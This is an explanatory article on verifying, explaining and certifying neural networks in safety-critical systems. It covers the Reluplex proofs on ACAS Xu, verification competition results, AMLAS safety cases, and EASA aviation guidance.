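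Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems made of linear equations and bounds. It stores each unit's values before and after the ReLU step, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a unit only after correcting that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds it had calculated determined the state of all the others.

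### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Concerned about memory in certified aircraft hardware, they explored replacing the table with neural networks. The prototype used 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

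Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed and all were representative, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the failure rate of two per million encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered all inputs in a region, and used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks where it held | Networks where it failed | Unsettled |
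|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Under similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
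| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in other regions | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |

The failure of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable and revealed a mistake in the property itself. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may score "clear" worst even when the other aircraft is far away.

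These results have limits even when the properties are right. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. They proved properties of the advice, but left for later work whether aircraft that follow it avoid collisions.

### What solvers can do in 2026

Proving property 6 for a single network took Reluplex about 50 hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. All three ran on graphics processors, so better hardware probably accounts for some of the improvement.

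The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams in the previous year, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark of very small networks, so the overall figure gives a rather favourable impression. The results for individual benchmarks vary more:

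| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

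Difficulty depends on the network's operations and the size of the input region, as well as the size of the network. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. In some VGG-16 problems, only a single pixel could change. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose these regions and sometimes removed the easiest problems, so the table does not show what share of an engineer's own requirements a solver could settle.

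Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One benchmark used image classifiers trained this way. The standard-sized network designed to tolerate brightness changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a solver could prove that 66.0% were classified correctly and would remain so under any such change. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 steps achieved 57.2% and 35.5%.

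Solvers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT came fourth. The winner had one such result, on a benchmark designed to expose these mistakes. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner did. Those proofs may be correct, but the competition would rarely have caught a false one because the benchmark's creators had removed most problems that had counterexamples.

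An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network, but has no equally simple check for a proof. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce their proofs. Even a correct proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer in the product rounds its numbers.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A solver can check a property only if it is written as conditions on numbers. This is easy for ACAS Xu because "directly ahead" corresponds to a range of angles. A pedestrian detector should output "pedestrian" whenever the image contains a pedestrian. No known formula over pixel values defines which images do, and such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

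Engineers therefore verify properties that they can write down. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one labelled image do not alter the network's answer. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each of the 3,072 values by at most one brightness step allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. A proof covers all of them, which no test could do. But they look almost identical to a person, and an image in which the same pedestrian has moved two steps to the left is normally outside the range. The MetaRoom benchmark uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but its example movement is a hundredth of a millimetre.

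Another approach is to use a second network to describe the images. In one competition benchmark, a generator network produces a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and the solver checks whether the network being verified estimates that distance correctly. This allows "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" to be expressed as a condition on numbers. The proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and the generator is also a trained network that may produce poor pictures of vehicles.

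Sentence classifiers present the same difficulty. Those in the competition receive 30 numbers that a language model has calculated from a sentence. Each property in the benchmark covers the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. A solver can prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. However, a customer's wording may produce numbers outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that calculates them.

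Many engineering requirements are easier to state. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given sensor readings, and others require it to move in a consistent direction as the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 of these problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. For a network with a few physical inputs, a proof may be the strongest verification evidence available.

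### Which difficulties come from opacity

If the developers could replace a network with a readable program that gave exactly the same outputs, any remaining difficulty in verification could not be due to opacity.

The pedestrian detector would still have no definition of a pedestrian, and people would still have to label its test images. Property 2 of ACAS Xu would still be wrong. These are failures of specification. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review and survey on verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems, likewise separates problems with specifying what a system should learn from problems with designing its tests.

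A reviewer would easily notice the spike at 87 km/h in a readable program, so missing it is a result of opacity. Readability would not change the 3/n limit, but it would let reviewers again provide the other evidence that conventional software relies on. It might also make some proofs faster. Engineers who prove properties of conventional programs often supply intermediate facts about what each part does, and such facts are hard to write for the middle layers of a network.

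Failures under distribution shift come partly from incomplete data and partly from the lack of explainability. If the training and test data include no stops on gravel, the network could fail there even if everyone understood it. With a readable program, though, an engineer might have noticed that it relied on something that changes on gravel and arranged a test before delivery. If a detector misses wheelchairs because its training images contained none, an explanation might help the team discover the cause, but they would still have to collect the images.

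## Validation, expert judgement and the safety case

Tests and proofs can show how well a network meets its written requirements. Someone must still decide whether the network is good enough for its intended use. In their SEBoK article, Brown and colleagues argue that experts need explainable results to make this decision.

### The argument from expert judgement

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

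1. Engineers validate a system by obtaining test results, comparing them with expected results, deducing the degree of compliance and deciding whether that degree is acceptable.
2. The decision on acceptability rests on expert judgement.
3. To judge a result, an expert has to understand it in relation to the context of use.
4. The results therefore need to be explainable.

Brown and colleagues add that AI behaviour is hard to explain, so engineers struggle to judge how far they can trust a system's future performance.

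Few engineers would dispute the description of validation or deny the role of judgement, although a project can exercise that judgement earlier. Suppose the validation plan for a pedestrian detector allows it to miss at most two of 2,000 pedestrians in ordinary town traffic. Experts have to choose the limit and the town in advance, but comparing the final count with that limit takes no expertise.

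The step from understanding a result to explaining it is weaker. Suppose the detector misses two people sitting on the kerb between parked cars. To judge this result, an expert needs to know how often people sit there, whether the car would have hit them and whether a driver would have seen them. None of this requires knowing why the network missed them. The argument therefore holds only if nobody can understand a result in context without knowing why the model produced it.

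That premise is true in some cases. If the manufacturer wants to sell the car in a colder country, the expert has to judge whether 2,000 pedestrians in one town can represent people in heavy coats on snowy streets. That depends on which differences affect the network's output. Without a known mechanism like the slip rule's, the expert has only earlier test results and general experience of similar networks, unless an explanation method can add to them.

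People accept human experts without examining how their brains work. McEver, in INCOSE's 2026 special issue, notes that a hospital decides which procedures a fully trained surgeon may perform alone, which need a second opinion and what triggers a review. He uses the comparison to separate an AI system's technical readiness from an organisation's decision to delegate a task to it. The comparison also shows that a track record can support acceptance. But hospitals have long experience of how a surgeon's skill carries over from one patient to the next, while engineers have much less experience of how a network's performance carries over to new cases. A surgeon can also answer questions about a doubtful case.

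### Good results with a bad basis

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, make one of the better cases for using explanations in assurance, which they define as justified confidence in a system. Their example is a pair of networks that predict whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The developers trained both on 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on 231 others. The networks performed almost equally well, with one right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%.

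The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no importance to ethnicity, gender or age. It relied more on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's settings, as a clinician would. The other network gave more importance to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone is not enough to decide whether a model is a suitable adviser in a safety-critical situation.

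*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) discusses a risk model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. These patients did have fewer complications in the data, because doctors treated them aggressively. In a test on similar records, this mistake would improve the model's score. Even a test at another hospital might not reveal it if doctors there also treated asthma patients aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who could do without intensive treatment, these patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

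A doctor who learned that the model treats asthma as protective would probably see the problem at once. An engineer could discover this behaviour without looking inside the model, by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" and watching the predicted risk fall. This check is both a counterfactual explanation and a test of behaviour, so the choice between knowing a model's internals and knowing its behaviour is less stark than the dispute suggests. Here the expert needs to choose the right test and know enough medicine to recognise a wrong answer.

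The ventilator example has weaknesses that McDermid and colleagues largely acknowledge. Explanation methods are often approximate and incomplete, and overstating their rigour encourages unjustified trust. Ignoring gender rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. All the patients came from one dataset, so the comparison doesn't show which network would do better elsewhere. A chart can show that a network relies on age, but people have to judge whether that reliance is justified.

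McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as it is for conventional software, and suggest that explainability may therefore play a greater part. That forecast is plausible, but weak test evidence doesn't make an explanation more faithful, so engineers would still have to establish separately how far they can rely on it.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

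The philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it relieves pain, and they were right to because it worked. By that standard, using an accurate, well-tested diagnostic network is at least as justified as prescribing many accepted medicines.

According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, London considers this the only approach consistent with evidence-based medicine. The review identifies Luciano Floridi as the leading figure on the other side. It found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

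Others doubt that explanations achieve what their advocates expect. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questions the assumption that clinicians have the technical and quantitative expertise to scrutinise a model. According to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a model can achieve its other goals without explainability, and the benefits of explainability had yet to be proven in practice. The survey says, however, that explanations might be necessary where a wrong classification could lead to deaths.

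One problem with comparing neural networks to medicines is that every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a retrained network is in effect a new product.

The other concerns the evidence. In a randomised drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients chosen at random and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Most tests of networks measure only how well the outputs agree with existing records, and the asthma model could have passed such a test. A manufacturer that wants to rely on medicine's standard should therefore have to measure what happens when people use the network, and keep checking after its release. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to explain the network.

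According to *"Just" accuracy?*, procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. If a hospital has one bed and two patients, the patient who doesn't get it may be owed a reason. If so, that reason is a stakeholder need, and a system that cannot supply it fails validation however accurate it is. A pedestrian has no comparable need for an explanation when a vehicle detects them and brakes in time.

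### The view that the worry is misdirected

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) is a network of universities that does research for the US Department of Defense. In its June 2026 perspective, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle report that many systems engineers consider the alarm about AI "misdirected" because they have worked with non-deterministic algorithms for decades. Throughout that time, they have been responsible for making systems behave as intended and fail without catastrophe.

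The precedent has limited relevance to explanation, because non-determinism and opacity are different properties. Some aircraft-tracking programs, for example, make thousands of random guesses about an aircraft's position and keep those that fit the radar signal. Their answers vary slightly from run to run, but an engineer can explain every step. Nobody can explain how a network with frozen weights reaches its answer, even though it normally gives the same answer to the same input. Long experience with tracking programs therefore doesn't show that engineers know how to accept such a network.

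Szajnfarber and colleagues, writing about AI risks in general, report that their community has no definitive answer on whether, when and how AI is different. They also list explainability among the subjects in which systems engineers need training.

They do identify two protections that many engineered products have. Physics tends to dampen unpredictable behaviour, and usually only professional operators control the system. If a braking controller gives one wrong command for a hundredth of a second, the car's speed barely changes. A chatbot's wrong answer goes straight to a user who may have no relevant training. The case for accepting an unexplained network is therefore stronger for products with these protections.

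SEBoK's conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. For example, a test on a large enough random sample can justify accepting the complaint-sorting language model. The conclusion is much more convincing when the test data may contain the same mistake as the network, or when experts have to extend the results to untested conditions.

### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Engineers often set out the reasons for accepting a system in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, provides a method for building a safety case for components that use machine learning. The method consists of reusable patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence.

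AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, meaning that training ends before delivery. It has six stages, which engineers carry out alongside development:

| Stage | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | Identify how the detector could contribute to a collision |
| Safety requirements | State how often, and by what distance, it must recognise a pedestrian |
| Data | Specify the images for training and testing, and check that they meet the specification |
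| Learning | Train the network and justify the choice of model |
| Verification | Test the network on images that its developers did not use |
| Deployment | Install it in the car and test it with the real camera and brakes |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a machine learning component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. The full process produces 34 items of evidence. Engineers present the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link each claim to its context, the strategy for arguing it and the evidence.

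According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. An engineer can therefore meet them without explaining the network. If such a safety case is an adequate basis for acceptance, an explanation is useful evidence in some cases but not required in every case.

### An argument for a pedestrian detector

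The fragment below is for an invented detector, with illustrative figures.

- **Claim A:** The detector is acceptably safe as part of the emergency brake.
  - Context: dry town roads in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h.
  - Strategy: argue separately about performance, robustness, the test data and the cues the detector uses.
- **Claim B:** The detector recognises at least 99.9% of pedestrians in the car's path before they are 25 metres away.
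  - Justification: from 50 km/h, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car travels about 7 metres in the half second before the brakes act and another 14 metres while stopping.
  - Evidence: 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which support the claim with 95% confidence.
- **Claim C:** Ordinary changes in brightness do not stop the detector from recognising a pedestrian.
  - Evidence: tests at different brightness levels, and proofs for selected images.
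- **Claim D:** The test encounters represent those the car will meet.
  - Evidence: a comparison with traffic surveys, covering clothing, posture, road layout and light.
- **Claim E:** The detector responds to pedestrians themselves and does not depend on their surroundings.
  - Evidence: attribution maps for 500 images, and tests with altered images.

The attribution maps under Claim E are the explanation of the detector's behaviour, and are meant to reveal cues that nobody thought to check. For example, if most of the pedestrians in the training and test images were on zebra crossings, the detector could rely partly on the stripes and still pass the tests for Claim B. The comparison under Claim D should reveal the excess of crossings, but only if somebody thought to count them.

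Before the maps can support Claim E, the team must show that the method reflects what this network computes. The randomisation test is only a first step towards showing this. The images must also cover the stated context, including the situations where a miss would be most dangerous, and the car must run the same network the team examined, with the same weights.

The team should also show that its reviewers would notice a fault if there were one. It could train 20 copies of the detector to rely on crossings or less obvious cues, and 20 normal copies, then ask reviewers to judge each from its maps without knowing which is which. Suppose they reject 18 of the 20 faulty copies and pass 18 of the 20 normal ones. If the team initially put the chance of such a fault in the real detector at 10%, a clean review would reduce it to

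(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

If the reviewers had caught only eight of the faulty copies, a clean review would reduce the chance to 6.9%. Results for planted faults may also overstate the reviewers' ability, because a real fault could involve a cue that is harder to see.

The team can test Claim E directly by erasing the stripes of the crossing from a picture and checking whether the detector still recognises the pedestrian. One confirmed dependence on crossings would defeat the claim, whereas maps that show nothing unusual support it only to the extent that the reviewers have shown they can find faults.

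### The Trusted AI Challenge

SERC and the US Army tried out ways of engineering trust in a student competition, the Trusted AI Challenge. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge* (2024) gives its aim as building trustworthy systems from less trustworthy components, rather than improving the AI models. According to SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025), seven university teams took part in three rounds between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and all but Arizona, which missed the final round, finished.

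The teams had to guide troops through a simulated minefield. Drones surveyed the ground, an AI estimator and a human expert judged where the mines were, and ground vehicles cleared a path. The accuracy of both the estimator and the expert varied with terrain, visibility and weather. The teams could not modify or retrain the mine detectors, whose training conditions did not fully match the mission. In the first round they received a table showing the AI's accuracy, which ranged from 56% to 96%, in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid.

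Seven judges rated the teams on twelve statements, using a seven-point scale. According to Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, only the scores of sponsor and industry judges counted, to remove academic bias. The criteria included quantitative assurance, risk monitoring and the infrastructure for validating trust, but none specifically covered whether a team could explain the AI's outputs.

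Opacity was still a problem for the teams. In their article on the results in INCOSE's special issue, Saliba, Meno and colleagues discuss control policies trained by reinforcement learning, which may choose effective actions without any understandable rationale. This makes it harder to verify the policies and assess their risks, and harder for operators to decide how far to trust them. They argue that in safety-critical settings users need to understand why a system acted as well as what it did.

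The University of Virginia, one of the top-performing teams, used a learned policy and added two human-readable measures. The *accuracy avoidance ratio* is the percentage of a ground vehicle's moves into cells where mine detection is less than 50% accurate, so lower is better. If two of 40 moves enter such cells, the ratio is 5%. *Surrounding scan confidence* is the average predicted accuracy in the scanned cells around the vehicle. For four cells with accuracies of 95%, 73%, 57% and 95%, it is 80%. An operator can use these figures to judge how risky a move is, but not to find out why the policy chose it.

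Other teams also relied mainly on evidence of how their systems behaved. Purdue compared human and AI performance in different conditions, then favoured human estimates on rocky or swampy ground and AI estimates on sandy or wooded ground. Stevens ran thousands of randomised simulations and kept logs for operators to review after a mission. Old Dominion displayed confidence scores with information about the terrain. Saliba, Meno and colleagues say such scores are a proxy for explainability and are not enough on their own.

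The article also treats too much trust as a danger. In an earlier experiment by Robinette and colleagues, participants in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot and ignored clearly marked exits. An explanation could have a similar effect if it made operators more willing to rely on a mine detector without making the detector more accurate. Validation should therefore check whether operators rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

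The Challenge produced designs and simulation results, but SERC lists evaluation with real-world operators as a future step, so there is no evidence yet from the competition that explanations improve operators' decisions. The results do show that teams can make considerable progress with an opaque component if they know where it performs badly, although the organisers supplied much of that knowledge in advance.

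### Test evidence beyond the model

In another article in the INCOSE issue, Cody and Beling describe how the scope of test and evaluation has grown. In 2020 engineers were learning to test a machine learning model as part of a system. By 2025 they also had to consider the system's users, its surroundings and its changes over time. Cody and Beling expect that by 2030 AI will increasingly produce the requirements, code and tests, so engineers will also have to evaluate the process that generates them.

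They warn that an AI assistant might produce evidence that is "structurally complete but epistemically thin". For example, a safety case for the pedestrian detector could have evidence under every claim even though all the generated tests repeated the same easy daylight scenes. An expert who checked only that each claim had evidence would accept the safety case.

They give explanation a practical role, citing research that used explainable AI and counterfactuals to find a system's *performance envelope*, the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. For example, if changing a pedestrian's coat from red to grey makes a detector miss her, engineers have found a condition to test more thoroughly.

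Cody and Beling want engineers to link performance envelopes, data records, test results and measurements of users' trust to a model of the whole system. They think many high-consequence systems need more than a *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Their list of evidence doesn't include explanations of individual outputs. The proposal is a forecast based on research and workshop themes, and they report no trial of it. For the pedestrian detector, such links would show which evidence would no longer be valid after the manufacturer retrained the network. The comparison of test encounters with traffic surveys could still apply, but the team would have to repeat the performance tests, the robustness proofs and the attribution maps.

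## What certification rules ask for

Before an aircraft or similar product can enter service, its manufacturer usually has to convince an authority that it meets the rules. If the product uses a neural network, the authority may require an explanation of the network. As of late 2026, this depends on the industry and on who would receive the explanation. Aviation has the most detailed proposals, although much of the material is still guidance or in draft.

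### Learning assurance

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. But most of the proof must come from *learning assurance*, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements, handle data it has not seen (generalisation) and stay stable when conditions vary (robustness).

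Learning assurance covers what traceability under DO-178C cannot. System-level requirements work as before, but EASA accepts that the design layers produced by training need significantly different methods.

Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with a Swiss start-up, describes the resulting process as W-shaped. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and verification up the right. The W adds a second V for data and training. For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, the process might run as follows:

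1. The engineers define the operational design domain, for example daylight with at least 5 km of visibility.
2. They write requirements for the images, collect them, and check that they are complete and representative.
3. They train the network and verify it on images kept back from training.
4. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may use coarser numbers, and verify it again because the conversion can change its outputs.
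5. They test the complete subsystem against its original requirements.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives call for measurable limits on how badly a network could do on new data. The simplest such limit comes from a standard statistical result. If a network gets a share ê of n independent test images wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on images of the same kind is at most

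ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If a network gets 2% of 10,000 test images wrong, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is 2% + 1.2% = 3.2%. This calculation does not depend on why the network made its mistakes and, like the 3/n limit, holds only if the test images represent the operational design domain.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps exist within a system's operational design domain (ODD). EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, boxes that each cover a small range of every parameter, and checking the data and the network's stability in each one. If each parameter is split into ten intervals, the number of boxes grows from 1,000 with three parameters to 100 million with eight. The paper describes showing that coverage is complete in such spaces as a significant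 engineering hurdle.

Opacity also makes it harder to choose parameters. If a network recognises distant aircraft mainly by their condensation trails, engineers have to suspect this before they know to add trails to the grid.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, and says researchers have responded with formal proof methods, starting with Reluplex. For certification, then, proving something about a network may count for more than plausibly explaining how it works, even if nobody understands the network.

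### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA's definition of explainability resembles Pullum's, but it adds that the information must be reliable and provided at the right time and level of detail. EASA says that developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators need detail about the network's inner workings, while pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users need information they can act on.

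The concept paper has nine objectives for the engineering audience, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. Only the first three deal directly with explanations of how the network works. The applicant should list the groups that need an explanation, describe what each one needs, and document methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that there are no unintended behaviours.

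EASA's examples of suitable methods for image networks include saliency maps, local approximations and images that most strongly activate part of the network. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge. That caution seems right, because some of these methods did poorly in tests of faithfulness.

The other six objectives concern confidence, monitoring and records:

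- The system should indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04).
- It should monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07).
- The applicant should ensure that the results of this monitoring are recorded (EXP-08).
- The applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09).

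An engineer could meet all six without knowing why the network gave any particular output. For the traffic detector, a recorder might store the camera images and the warnings in sequence. If the system is on board an aircraft, EASA expects a memory that survives a crash. Investigators could then establish from the recording that the camera captured the other aircraft and the network failed to report it, but they would not yet know why.

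EASA puts learning assurance before explainability, which its concept paper describes as "impractical" without the confidence that assurance provides. In the SEBoK argument, by contrast, experts need explainable results before they can accept a system. EASA's order is sensible at least for post-hoc methods, because an explanation of a badly trained network has little value as evidence that the network is safe.

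EASA concedes that the W-shaped process may not make a complex neural network transparent enough. It therefore has separate provisions on safety risk mitigation for applicants who cannot explain the "AI black box" well enough to satisfy every objective. These applicants may need to address the remaining risk in other ways. In practice, EASA expects every applicant to provide an explanation but does not require a complete one for approval.

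### Explanations for people in operation

The explanation end users need depends on how much authority the system has. EASA's levels run from assistance to full autonomy, but EASA does not expect the need for explanation to simply increase with each level.

| AI level | Example from EASA | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | No more than for existing systems |
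| 1B | Assistant that suggests a diversion | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough for the user to cooperate with the system |
| 2B | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and work towards a shared goal |
| 3A | Drones supervised by one person on the ground | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

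Operational explanation is no longer needed at Level 3B, where nobody is left to catch a mistake. EASA expects that engineers and investigators will still need explanations at all three levels, so they become responsible for finding mistakes.

From EASA's Level 1B upward, the applicant should decide which outputs need an explanation and present each explanation clearly. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to judge the decision. If an assistant recommends diverting to one airport rather than another, for example, EASA's suggested content would include the goal, the sources of the data, the trade-offs between operational needs, cost and risk, and the weight given to each factor.

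Designers can supply much of this without examining the network's internals, because they know which weather service it uses and they chose the goal. But the weight of each factor probably has to come from an attribution method, which raises questions about baselines and faithfulness. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing a cockpit assistant that compares options for the crew. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the company aims to let the crew trace the software's reasoning. The assistant was a finalist in a competition EASA ran in September 2026, but that is not a certification.

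EASA treats the timing of explanations as part of the design. If an AI system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because this changes how the aircraft performs. Explanations should be shorter in an emergency, when a long one could take more attention than it saves. EASA also counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent explainability". Pilots use this knowledge to work out the reason for a decision themselves. It could help them anticipate ordinary behaviour, but training can teach only what the developers know about the network.

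### The limit on criticality

Explaining a neural network's behavior is not enough to get it approved for the most critical functions. In aviation, each hardware or software item has a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will initially accept only applications whose machine learning components contain no Level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will start with Level D. For now, it also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within these components.

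The learned anti-skid controller from earlier sections would probably fall outside this limit. If its failure could send an airliner off the end of the runway, the controller would need Level A or B, however well the supplier explained it.

EASA gives two reasons for the limit: there is little operational experience with the guidance, and there is no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It does not list opacity as a reason, but elsewhere in the paper it says that the complexity of machine learning models makes them opaque and so harder to verify than rule-based software. Opacity therefore seems to be part of why those methods are missing, but better explanations alone would not remove the limit.

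One likely reason Level C is a more comfortable place to start is that the corresponding failure target takes far less testing to demonstrate. Level C is associated with "major" failures, for which the usual target for large aeroplanes is at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By the 3/T rule, showing that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each. The target for catastrophic failures would take ten thousand times as many hours, although the comparison is rough because authorities do not normally assign failure rates to software.

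### What is in force

Issue 02 is not binding in itself, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a special condition, a legal instrument that adds requirements where existing rules do not cover a novel feature. EASA issued a final special condition for this purpose, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022. In its AI Roadmap 2.0, EASA says that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects this way.

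EASA's first formal proposal for general AI rules, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the elements they address include explainability, robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. AVweb reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

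The September paper calls for a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context", which could be interpreted in very different ways. It also covers AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool needs qualification, the formal process of establishing that people can rely on it, if a safety-related activity relies on its unverified output. It may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies the output.

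In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on its opening chapters, the draft describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer would show that an output occurred within the declared conditions instead of tracing it to a rule. The post also describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance for systems that clearly make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA adopts this, an unexplained network's measured benefits could reduce the assurance it needs.

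The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours introducing AI step by step. The roadmap is a plan, so it does not oblige applicants to explain a network, but they must still satisfy the FAA on each project under its existing rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as adapting established safety principles and working on transparency, data quality, model validation and monitoring.

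Since 2019, a joint committee of industry and regulators has also been writing a standard for developing aviation systems that contain machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, so applicants do not yet have a finished version to follow. Supporting material on use cases and reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

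### Road vehicles

The standards for road vehicles leave more to the manufacturer's own argument.

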